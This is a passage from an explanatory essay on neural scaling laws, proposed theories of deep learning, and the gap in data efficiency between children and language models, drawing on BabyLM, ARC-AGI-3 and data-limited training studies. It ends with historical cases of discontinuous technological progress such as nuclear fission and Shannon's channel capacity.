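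The correction also lowered the estimate of how much room for improvement is left. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the estimated reducible loss fell from 0.23 to 0.16. But E is only an estimate of how unpredictable text is, extrapolated from one kind of network, so a better learner might well reach a loss below E.

Recent research supports Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data more than it supports the exact formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates scaling laws to what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. But *Evaluating the Robustness of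 Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice held up.

The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's exponents but, like Kaplan's formula, lets size and data interact instead of adding their penalties. In one set of tests, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds. But for predictions furthest from the fitted data, the improvement was only about 6%.

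The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but smaller models cost less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers therefore train small models on far more data than the ratio implies.

### Better constants and better exponents

A discovery could improve a scaling law by lowering the reducible loss by a constant factor at every level of compute, or by changing the exponent so that the loss falls faster as compute grows. Only a change in the exponent alters how much extra compute is needed to halve the loss. If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If the exponent were −0.10, halving it would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much.

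The next table compares two improvements to a method whose exponent is −0.05. One makes each unit of compute ten times as effective, which improves only the constant. The other doubles the exponent but gives no advantage at the starting point. The figures show reducible loss as a percentage of the old method's reducible loss at the starting point.

| Compute, relative to the starting point | Old method | Better constant | Better exponent |
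|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 45% | 25% |

The benefit of the better constant always equals that of ten times more compute, while the benefit of the better exponent grows from nothing in the first row to the equivalent of a thousand times more compute in the second and a million times more in the third. Researchers could therefore easily overlook a better exponent in small experiments, especially if the new method also had a worse constant. When someone later ran the method at full scale, the improvement might look like a sudden leap.

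Actual exponents depend on what researchers measure. Kaplan's group found an exponent of about −0.05 for the total loss, which includes E. In the Chinchilla formula, when model size and data grow in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). This is about −0.18 with Epoch's constants, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times more compute. With DeepMind's original constants, it would take about 88 times more. A method that doubled Epoch's exponent would need only seven times more compute to halve the reducible loss.

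Most known improvements to algorithms have changed the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent, which is the more powerful change. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu compared models for translation, language modelling, speech and images. Better designs reduced the error but didn't seem to change the exponent that linked it to the amount of data. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar result for many later innovations. Their main exception was the change from LSTMs to Transformers, one of the most important inventions in the field, which improved the exponent for compute without needing a new law of learning.

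Chinchilla is a partial exception. Under Kaplan's recipe, ten times more compute came with only 1.8 times more data, which reduces the data penalty by about 19% on Epoch's constants. The Chinchilla recipe increases network size and data at the same rate, which reduces the penalty by about 34%. It therefore gave a steeper improvement than Kaplan's, but only by making better use of existing networks.

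Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. One explanation assumes that real data lie near a surface with few dimensions. If a network learns by filling in the gaps between examples, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times more data on a surface with d dimensions, so more dimensions mean a smaller exponent. Another explanation is that predicting text requires many separate skills, some much rarer than others, and that models learn the common ones first. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), the total frequency of the skills a model still lacks after learning the first n falls roughly as n^−a, which is also a power law.

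If the exponent comes entirely from the data, as both explanations suggest in their simplest form, a new learning principle could improve the constant but not the exponent. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training method, and the case of Transformers suggests that it does. Choosing better data might also help. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that removing redundant examples can, in theory, make error fall faster than any power law, and in tests on images they saw it fall faster than a power law.

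### Learning mechanics

Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and their twelve co-authors treat such regularities as the beginnings of the "learning mechanics" they propose in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Just as ordinary mechanics studies how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would study how training moves a network's parameters through the space of their possible values. The gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, play the role of forces.

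Unlike physicists, who had to infer the laws of motion from observation, engineers already know the exact rule by which their networks learn, because they wrote it. But they lack a simple account of what that rule does when it acts on billions of parameters at once.

The first of five lines of evidence for such a theory is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, which keep the layers of an ordinary network but remove the nonlinear steps between them. Under certain starting conditions, these networks learn the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs before weaker ones. Ordinary networks often similarly learn simple functions before complicated ones.

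The second line of evidence comes from studying theoretical networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network learns in one of two ways, depending on how its final layer scales with width. In the "lazy" regime, its internal features barely change, and it learns only by combining them differently. In the "rich" regime, it develops new features suited to the task. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed the same contrast in a finite network with 200 neurons. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its neurons lined up with the features of the network it was trained to imitate. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

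The third is the existence of simple empirical laws. Besides scaling laws, these include the "edge of stability", which concerns the steepest curvature of the loss around the network's current parameters. If the loss in a valley is sx²/2, where x is the distance from the bottom and s is the curvature, one training step with learning rate η moves the network from x to (1 − ηs)x. When s is greater than 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01), each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than it started. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when a network trains on all its data at every step, its curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Later work showed that the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, which stops the curvature from rising further.

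A fourth group of results concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Two of these are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples the network processes before each update. With the basic training method, these two act partly as a single setting, since doubling both while halving the number of updates often leaves the course of training almost unchanged.

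The last line of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. In one experiment, image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This suggests that they learned almost the same function and a simple theory might describe them all. Claims that networks share a universal way of representing the world are less secure, since the results depend on how researchers measure similarity.

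These results justify some optimism about a theory, although most of them describe simplified or special cases. Simon and his co-authors respond to the objection that decades of work have not produced a theory. They argue that deep learning's success is recent, experiments are now cheap and informative, and more scientists have joined the effort. They concede that a full theory of language models would take a long time, but expect theories of small parts to be useful sooner. Some researchers think the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and his co-authors agree that it needs one, but also want a theory of how networks learn from data.

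They also consider the objection that AI might work out the theory before people do. They expect human scientists working with AI to make the breakthroughs, and think people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. That is a good reason for people to want a theory, but it doesn't show that people will find it first.

Critics in the AI safety community mostly accept that some theory will emerge, but doubt it will be useful. They note that learning mechanics has mainly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that it doesn't try to identify the particular algorithms inside a trained network. One critic reports engineers saying that the academic theory hadn't helped them with large language models. Another infers from this failure that generalisation is mostly explained by the data. That inference is too quick, because different learners can get very different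 results from the same data. But the doubts about the theory's usefulness are fair, and the paper acknowledges that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

### A principle of least action

Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, make the more ambitious claim that learning itself follows a law of physics. A thrown ball's Lagrangian is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, and its action is the Lagrangian added up over the whole flight. According to the principle of least action, the ball takes a stationary path, meaning that tiny changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged. Guo and Schölkopf propose that learning algorithms likewise come from stationary paths of a "learning Lagrangian".

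They use this idea to recover three known results. They start with Fermat's principle, that light takes the quickest path, and look for the data that reach a given accuracy with the fewest observations. For linear regression with p unknown coefficients, n suitably standardised observations and noise of variance σ², the lowest possible expected error is σ²(1 + p/n). With 10 coefficients, 10 well-chosen observations give an error of 2σ², and 20 give 1.5σ². This result is a special case of A-optimality, an established rule for designing experiments.

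The second result is Bellman's equation, the basis of many algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the equation's simplest form, the value of a situation equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the value of the situation that follows. Guo and Schölkopf acknowledge that the derivation is textbook material.

Their third result concerns Adam and RMSprop, two standard methods for training neural networks. Both divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that no parameter moves too fast or too slowly. Guo and Schölkopf propose a Lagrangian whose kinetic energy depends on the gradient, ∇ℓ, and the Fisher information, F, which measures how much information the data contain about the parameters. They then derive steps of the form F^(−1/2)∇ℓ, which both methods approximate.

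This derivation is less impressive than it sounds. Guo and Schölkopf put the Fisher information into the Lagrangian to get an efficient estimator, so it's no surprise that the result contains it. The last step also equates two expressions for kinetic energy, which determines the parameters' speed but not their direction. And since the three results use three different physical principles, they don't yet follow from a single law.

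Guo and Schölkopf offer no new algorithm and no evidence that their approach improves an old one. They leave experimental tests to future work. So far, their unifying description has led only to methods engineers already had, though such descriptions can still be valuable, as they often have been in physics.

### How much the laws have helped

The Chinchilla scaling law is the clearest case of a law that improved practice. DeepMind's Gopher, released in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The scaling analysis implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times the data, would do better with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This was a bold extrapolation, because Gopher's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets they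 had compared.

Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It also took much less compute to run because it was smaller. The table below uses Epoch's constants to estimate the penalties for four models of the period. It ignores differences in their training text and design, so it shows only the effect of their proportions.

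| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Size penalty | Data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

The older models were large enough but were trained on too little data. On these figures, a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. That is a large saving for a single result, but far from transformative. The result also partly corrected a mistake caused by Kaplan's earlier law, which had led developers to build oversized models.

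The second case comes more directly from mathematical theory. Developers can usually afford to train each large model only once, so they can't try many learning rates. They can tune a small model instead, but the best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider. Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, largely removes this problem.

Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, and each update changes all n of its weights by about η. Because the changes all help reduce the error, their effects add up rather than cancel, and the neuron's output changes by about nη. If an engineer widens the layer from 256 to 8,192 neurons, the same learning rate has about 32 times the effect on each neuron's output. For hidden layers trained with Adam, μP therefore divides the learning rate by 32. It also adjusts the starting weights and the other layers so that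 networks of any width learn features at a similar rate.

In tests on Transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as the networks grew under the standard settings, but stayed almost constant under μP. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as the main training run.

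Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, says in its announcement of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that developers now use μP for production-scale language models. Critics of the theory reply that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or with a much simpler model. The short argument above partly supports them, but Yang and Hu's full theory also showed that, of all the stable ways to scale a network's settings with width, only μP keeps features developing at their full rate. The theory still doesn't fully explain why the best settings stabilise at the modest widths engineers use.

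Both laws began as descriptions of training, and engineers now use them to decide how large to make an existing kind of learner, how much data to give it and which settings to use. A descriptive law can therefore become a practical guide. Theory has also inspired new training methods, such as the optimisers Shampoo and Muon, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists what makes an optimiser good as an open problem. The conjecture requires a principle that shows how to build a fundamentally better learner, and none of the known laws does that. A theory that explained the scaling exponent might come closer, because it would show whether a better learner could improve the exponent or whether the data alone determines it.

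## The gap in data efficiency between people and models

The known laws of training describe how much data a network needs, but people seem to learn from far less. Ilya Sutskever thinks this gap is evidence of a principle of learning that current systems lack. He helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and left OpenAI in 2024 to found the research company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

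### Sutskever's argument

Evolution may explain part of the gap. Sutskever thinks it probably gives people a large head start in sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but can already see well before the first lesson. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Since people still learn them reliably, he infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

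This is a reasonable inference, but people may learn recent skills by using old ones, as when they picture a quantity as a length, which they often do. Students also take their first programming course after many years of learning about language, objects and causes, so the course is only a small part of the data they have learned from.

Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever argues that developers train models on every competition problem they can find, which explains why the models win contests but make basic mistakes in ordinary programming. He credits the second student with an "it" factor that models lack. But both students have roughly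 the same kind of brain, so the example also suggests that narrow training can produce narrow skill even when the learning algorithm is good.

He also considers a specific explanation, the value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. A learner driver also senses at once how badly the lesson is going. Sutskever suggests that emotions may supply part of this function in people. He mentions a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks.

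Sutskever doesn't think value functions are the fundamental difference between people and models, because a system could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. But slower learning means more attempts, which is a form of data inefficiency. A better value function might therefore close part of the gap without a new principle of learning.

Sutskever told Patel that the way people learn points to "some machine learning principle", but said he couldn't freely discuss his ideas about it. He also acknowledged that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the principle harder to use. Human learning doesn't show whether one principle explains efficient learning, and he described no experiment that would.

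### How large the gap is

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. They estimate that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests.

The ratio is larger for many recent models. The table is based on the assumptions that a young teenager has experienced 100 million words and that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The developers (DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba) published the token counts.

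| Model | Training tokens | Approximate words | Multiple of a teenager's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 10,500 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

Reading makes little difference to these figures. A teenager who had read for an hour a day for ten years, at 200 words a minute, would add about 44 million words. The ratio for Qwen3 would still be nearly 190,000.

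However, the table shows how much text developers used, which is more than their models needed. Developers often train a small model on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. They had plenty of text and wanted to save computation, so they had little reason to make their models data-efficient.

The models also learn far more than any teenager does, including dozens of languages and large parts of law, medicine and programming. Sutskever accepts this, but says a 15-year-old knows what they do know "much more deeply". A fair comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same level in the same skill.

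### Other kinds of experience

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in, and the gap in data between children and models almost disappears if we also count what the child sees. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models learn from too narrow a source, estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 144 trillion bytes.

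But much of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, so sight can't be essential to efficient learning, although touch, hearing and other people's responses might partly replace it. A child also chooses what to look at and handle, so a child's experience may be worth more than the same amount of random video.

Researchers have so far struggled to combine vision and language in small models without using a lot of data, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a participant's account of a competition for data-efficient language models. This is only weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for moving around a room.

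People may have evolved a good learning algorithm, which could be Sutskever's missing principle. But the inborn training signals discussed earlier could also explain why people learn efficiently, without a single principle.

Trained models can also learn quickly. If a user gives a large model the meanings of three invented words, it can use them correctly in the next sentence without any change to its parameters. This learning within the prompt may be more like a teenager's driving lessons than the model's training is. On this view, the training corresponds to both evolution and early childhood.

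Models need a lot of data to develop the ability to learn from a prompt, however. The ability depends partly on circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that these circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times a child's total. What a model learns from the prompt also disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a person keeps learning on the job. Sutskever thinks a superintelligent system might at first resemble a very eager 15-year-old who could learn any profession but hadn't yet learned one.

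### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system learns in an unfamiliar environment. The system plays a series of small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal of each by trial and error. Its score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with people, who can solve all the games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores suggest that a failure that looks fundamental may be temporary. If models had lacked a principle essential to learning in new situations, six months of development should not have helped this much. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so one of them could have found a new principle, but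 improvements to existing methods seem a more likely cause.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day when it was connected to the games through different software, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's record of what had happened so far. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore came from how the model kept track of its experience, which engineers could improve without changing its training.

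The test measures efficiency within a game but doesn't count what the model learned beforehand. A model that had practised on a million similar games could score well even if it had learned very little from each. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. Sutskever similarly complained in the interview that developers take inspiration from tests when they decide what to train on.

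The results are therefore good evidence that present methods can produce fast learners, but not that they can do so from as little data as a person gets. They are also compatible with Sutskever's view, which he posted on X soon after the interview, that scaling will keep bringing improvements but something important will still be missing. He hasn't said what that is, so a rising score on any one test can't refute him.

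### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested data efficiency more directly by having researchers compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains that the organisers want both cheaper training methods and better evidence about how children learn. The organisers provide training texts, including speech to children, dialogue, children's stories and film subtitles.

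In the third round, in 2025, the organisers also limited each model to about ten passes through the data. They reasoned that a child never hears the same sentences hundreds of times, and that extra passes had favoured teams with more computers. Teams submitted 32 models. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easier material first, but changes to a network's design or training objective worked better.

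Some models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a grammar test, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. A network can evidently learn a great deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, so the very large ratios in the table don't apply to every skill.

The same models fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Raha Askari and colleagues also found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving too little information. This comparison is better evidence of a real gap than raw token counts, because the models and children had encountered roughly the same number of words. But it is still uneven, because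 children can also see who is speaking and what happens next.

Progress between rounds has been uneven. The organisers used the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, as a baseline for 2025. GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. In the 100-million-word track, its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the best new entry narrowly beat the baselines, 58.3 to 57.3. The larger track had only four participants, so its result is weak evidence that the field has run out of ideas.

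Another track let a small model learn from a teacher, such as a Llama model that scored its stories. The winner reached 54.4, less than GPT-BERT achieved from text alone. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of teaching is not yet as effective as ordinary training on natural text.

The fourth BabyLM round keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The new track should help show which methods work beyond English.

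### Limited text and unlimited computing

Other researchers limit the text but not the computation. They have a commercial reason, since developers increase the computation they use for training about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit falls quickly.

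In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for better ways to use 200 million tokens of web text. They first took a standard method and tuned the number of passes over the text and the size of the network. When either was too large, the network began to fit peculiarities of its training text, and its predictions on new text got worse.

They then increased weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero and so discourages needlessly complicated solutions. The best setting for large networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as networks got larger. Finally, they used ensembling, which means training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Ensembling helps because the networks make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

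The table gives the lowest loss each method should approach with unlimited computation. A method's data efficiency is how many times more data the standard method would need to match that loss.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, tuned | 3.75 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows rely on extrapolation. The best system the researchers built, an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method. They also trained one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so the final system needn't be large.

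When they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell at a similar rate for all three methods as the data increased, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The improvement is therefore in the constant rather than the exponent, and a change in the exponent would be more powerful, as the previous section described. If the trend continues, the methods would save about the same proportion of data at any scale.

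In a separate test, Kim and colleagues gave a Llama model extra training on mathematics. With standard settings, its average score was 30.6% after training on 4 billion tokens and 39.2% after 73 billion. Their method reached 40.6% with only 4 billion. Smaller batches added 3.9 percentage points, repeated passes over the data added 1.3, and an ensemble of eight models added 4.8. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because they didn't tune the 73-billion-token run in the same way, but the gain clearly came from several changes.

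The Slowrun competition, run by the research company Q Labs, sets a stricter limit of 100 million tokens but allows almost unlimited computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of networks with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the figure to 12.9 in *q0*. Inspired by Solomonoff induction, they built a crude substitute for its mixture of programs out of many neural networks. To produce these networks, they repeatedly raised the learning rate, which pushed a network away from its current solution, then lowered it so that the network settled into another, and saved a copy each time. Most new copies learned to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to all possible next tokens, as well as to predict the correct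 one. They then used text held back from training to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

With 256 passes through the data, this reduced the loss to 3.003, compared with 3.048 for a strong ensemble. Without the step in which copies learn from earlier ones, the loss was 3.028, so that step accounts for more than half of the improvement. But the ordinary ensemble had already achieved a tenfold gain in data efficiency, and the new techniques raised this only to about twelvefold. Further computation brought the gain to 12.9-fold. Reaching that level took 960 passes in total, or 96 billion tokens of processing, to save about 1.2 billion tokens of new text.

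Another way to get more out of a data set is to have a model rewrite it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started with 200 million tokens. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64, and instead inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains came on top of those from ensembling.

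The paraphrases and explanations came from Llama 3.1, which had been trained on trillions of tokens. The small network therefore benefited from far more than 200 million tokens of human writing. The researchers expect the method to work with a model trained only on the original data, but they couldn't afford to train a capable one from scratch.

All these gains combine several methods, most of them years old. One possible common principle, using many explanations instead of relying on one, fits ensembling but not weight decay or paraphrasing. The gains are also small compared with the gap. If the 12.9-fold improvement carried over in full to large models, it would reduce Warstadt and colleagues' estimate from 1,000–10,000 times a child's data to about 80–800 times.

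### Laboratories looking for better learning

Of the new laboratories working on data efficiency, Q Labs has published the clearest results. Its code and competition are public, so other teams can check and extend its work. So far, that work covers only models that are small by current standards. Flapping Airplanes, another of these laboratories, announced $180 million in funding in January 2026 to find ways to train AI on much less data.

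Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by the time of Sutskever's interview, has made the largest bet on an undisclosed idea. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that larger companies split their computing power among many projects and products, and that important ideas often take little computing power to test. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

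Sutskever agreed with Patel, however, that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A small laboratory could therefore find a better principle cheaply, but might still struggle to show that it beats systems on which rivals have spent billions. Investors have funded Sutskever because they trust his judgement, which is a reason to take the idea seriously but little evidence that it works.

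### What a single cause would look like

Researchers could test whether the gap has a single cause by making one change to an ordinary network and training it on about 100 million words. If one missing principle explains the gap and the change supplies it, grammar, understanding, conversation and learning within the prompt should all improve together to near human level. Removing the change should bring back all the old weaknesses. Ensembling and other partial remedies should also help much less once the change is in place, because they would be making up for the same fault.

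A method that cut data needs tenfold would be valuable, but closing the gap would take a reduction nearer a thousandfold. The method should also work in other fields, such as robotics, because Sutskever's claim is about learning in general. A method that worked only on text might just be a better inductive bias for language.

So far, models haven't improved on all their weaknesses together. BabyLM models do much better on grammar than on conversation. In the 10-million-word track, two versions of one model scored 58.3 and 58.0 on language tasks, but 8.4 and 26.7 on resemblance to human behaviour, which includes predicting how long people take to read each word. Some of that difference may be noise. Still, if one fault caused all these weaknesses, a model that partly overcame it should improve on all of them, and none of these models has.

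## What single discoveries have done to the pace of progress

Technologies rarely leap far ahead of their past trend, and when they do, the cause is rarely a new scientific principle. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020. The group wanted a base rate for sudden jumps in technology to help judge how likely one is in AI.

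The researchers picked inventions that people remember as sudden, such as the cotton gin, and collected data on performance before and after each one. They extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early the new result had arrived. Suppose a machine's output was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new machine now produces 800 units, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They call a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to stand out clearly.

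AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused the 14 jumps that were both large and robust. The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance per year of a large, robust jump, and these jumps contributed about 14% of its total progress.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends they expected to contain jumps. The results also depend on how one extends a trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was itself accelerating towards a limit. The second assumption fits the data better.

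*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Some were just extreme projects, such as the Great Eastern, the Pyramid of Djoser and the Paris Gun. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. The George Washington Bridge relied partly on a new theory of bridge design. Four more sped up Atlantic crossings: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile.

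The flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could likewise have predicted the jump caused by the missile.

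Only nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors clearly depended on surprises in basic science. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists had thought their theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 they found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later they found a related material that worked above 90 kelvin. Grace estimates that the 20th century had about 70 scientific discoveries of similar importance, probably few of which immediately provided a new capability. One was penicillin, which caused no jump in the American figures for syphilis cases or deaths. Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps more often than other kinds of progress do.

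Discoveries may matter more for the progress that follows them than for the immediate jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The pace changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump.

### Fission and Shannon's limit

Nuclear fission is probably the best historical example of a new principle that quickly had enormous effects. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nuclei had split. By the spring of 1939, several groups had shown that each split releases more neutrons, which could split other nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States tested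 the first bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery.

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had kept doubling in power every 500 years, reaching that level would have taken about 5,600 more years. AI Impacts estimates that the jump was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress, but it found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

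Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. Fission draws on a different physical force from chemical explosives, one that stores far more energy per kilogram. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so smaller amounts don't make a proportionally smaller bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Scientists also understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. Fermi had probably split uranium in 1934 without realising it, which supports the suggestion in *Foom & Doom 1* that chain reactions could arguably have been discovered years earlier.

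Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication took much longer to have its full effect. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that suitable codes can send data at any lower rate with as few errors as one likes. For a common type of channel, the capacity in bits per second is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000 can carry about 29,900 bits a second. An early commercial modem from 1962 sent 300 bits a second, and modems didn't reach 28,800 until 1994.

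Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist by averaging over codes chosen at random. The obvious way to decode such a code is to compare the noisy signal with every possible message, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ comparisons for 500-bit messages. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager described codes that could have come close to the limit with far less work, but they were still too demanding for the hardware of the time, and most researchers forgot them for about three decades. In 1993, Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which needed only about 17% more energy per bit than the theoretical minimum.

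Engineers had been closing the gap to Shannon's limit since the 1950s. A simple uncoded signal needs roughly nine times the minimum energy for similar reliability, so no code could reduce the energy needed by more than a factor of about nine, and each improvement left less room for the next. AI Impacts looked at how much data people could send over a given distance between 1840 and 2015 and found no sudden jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although this period includes both Shannon's theorem and turbo codes.

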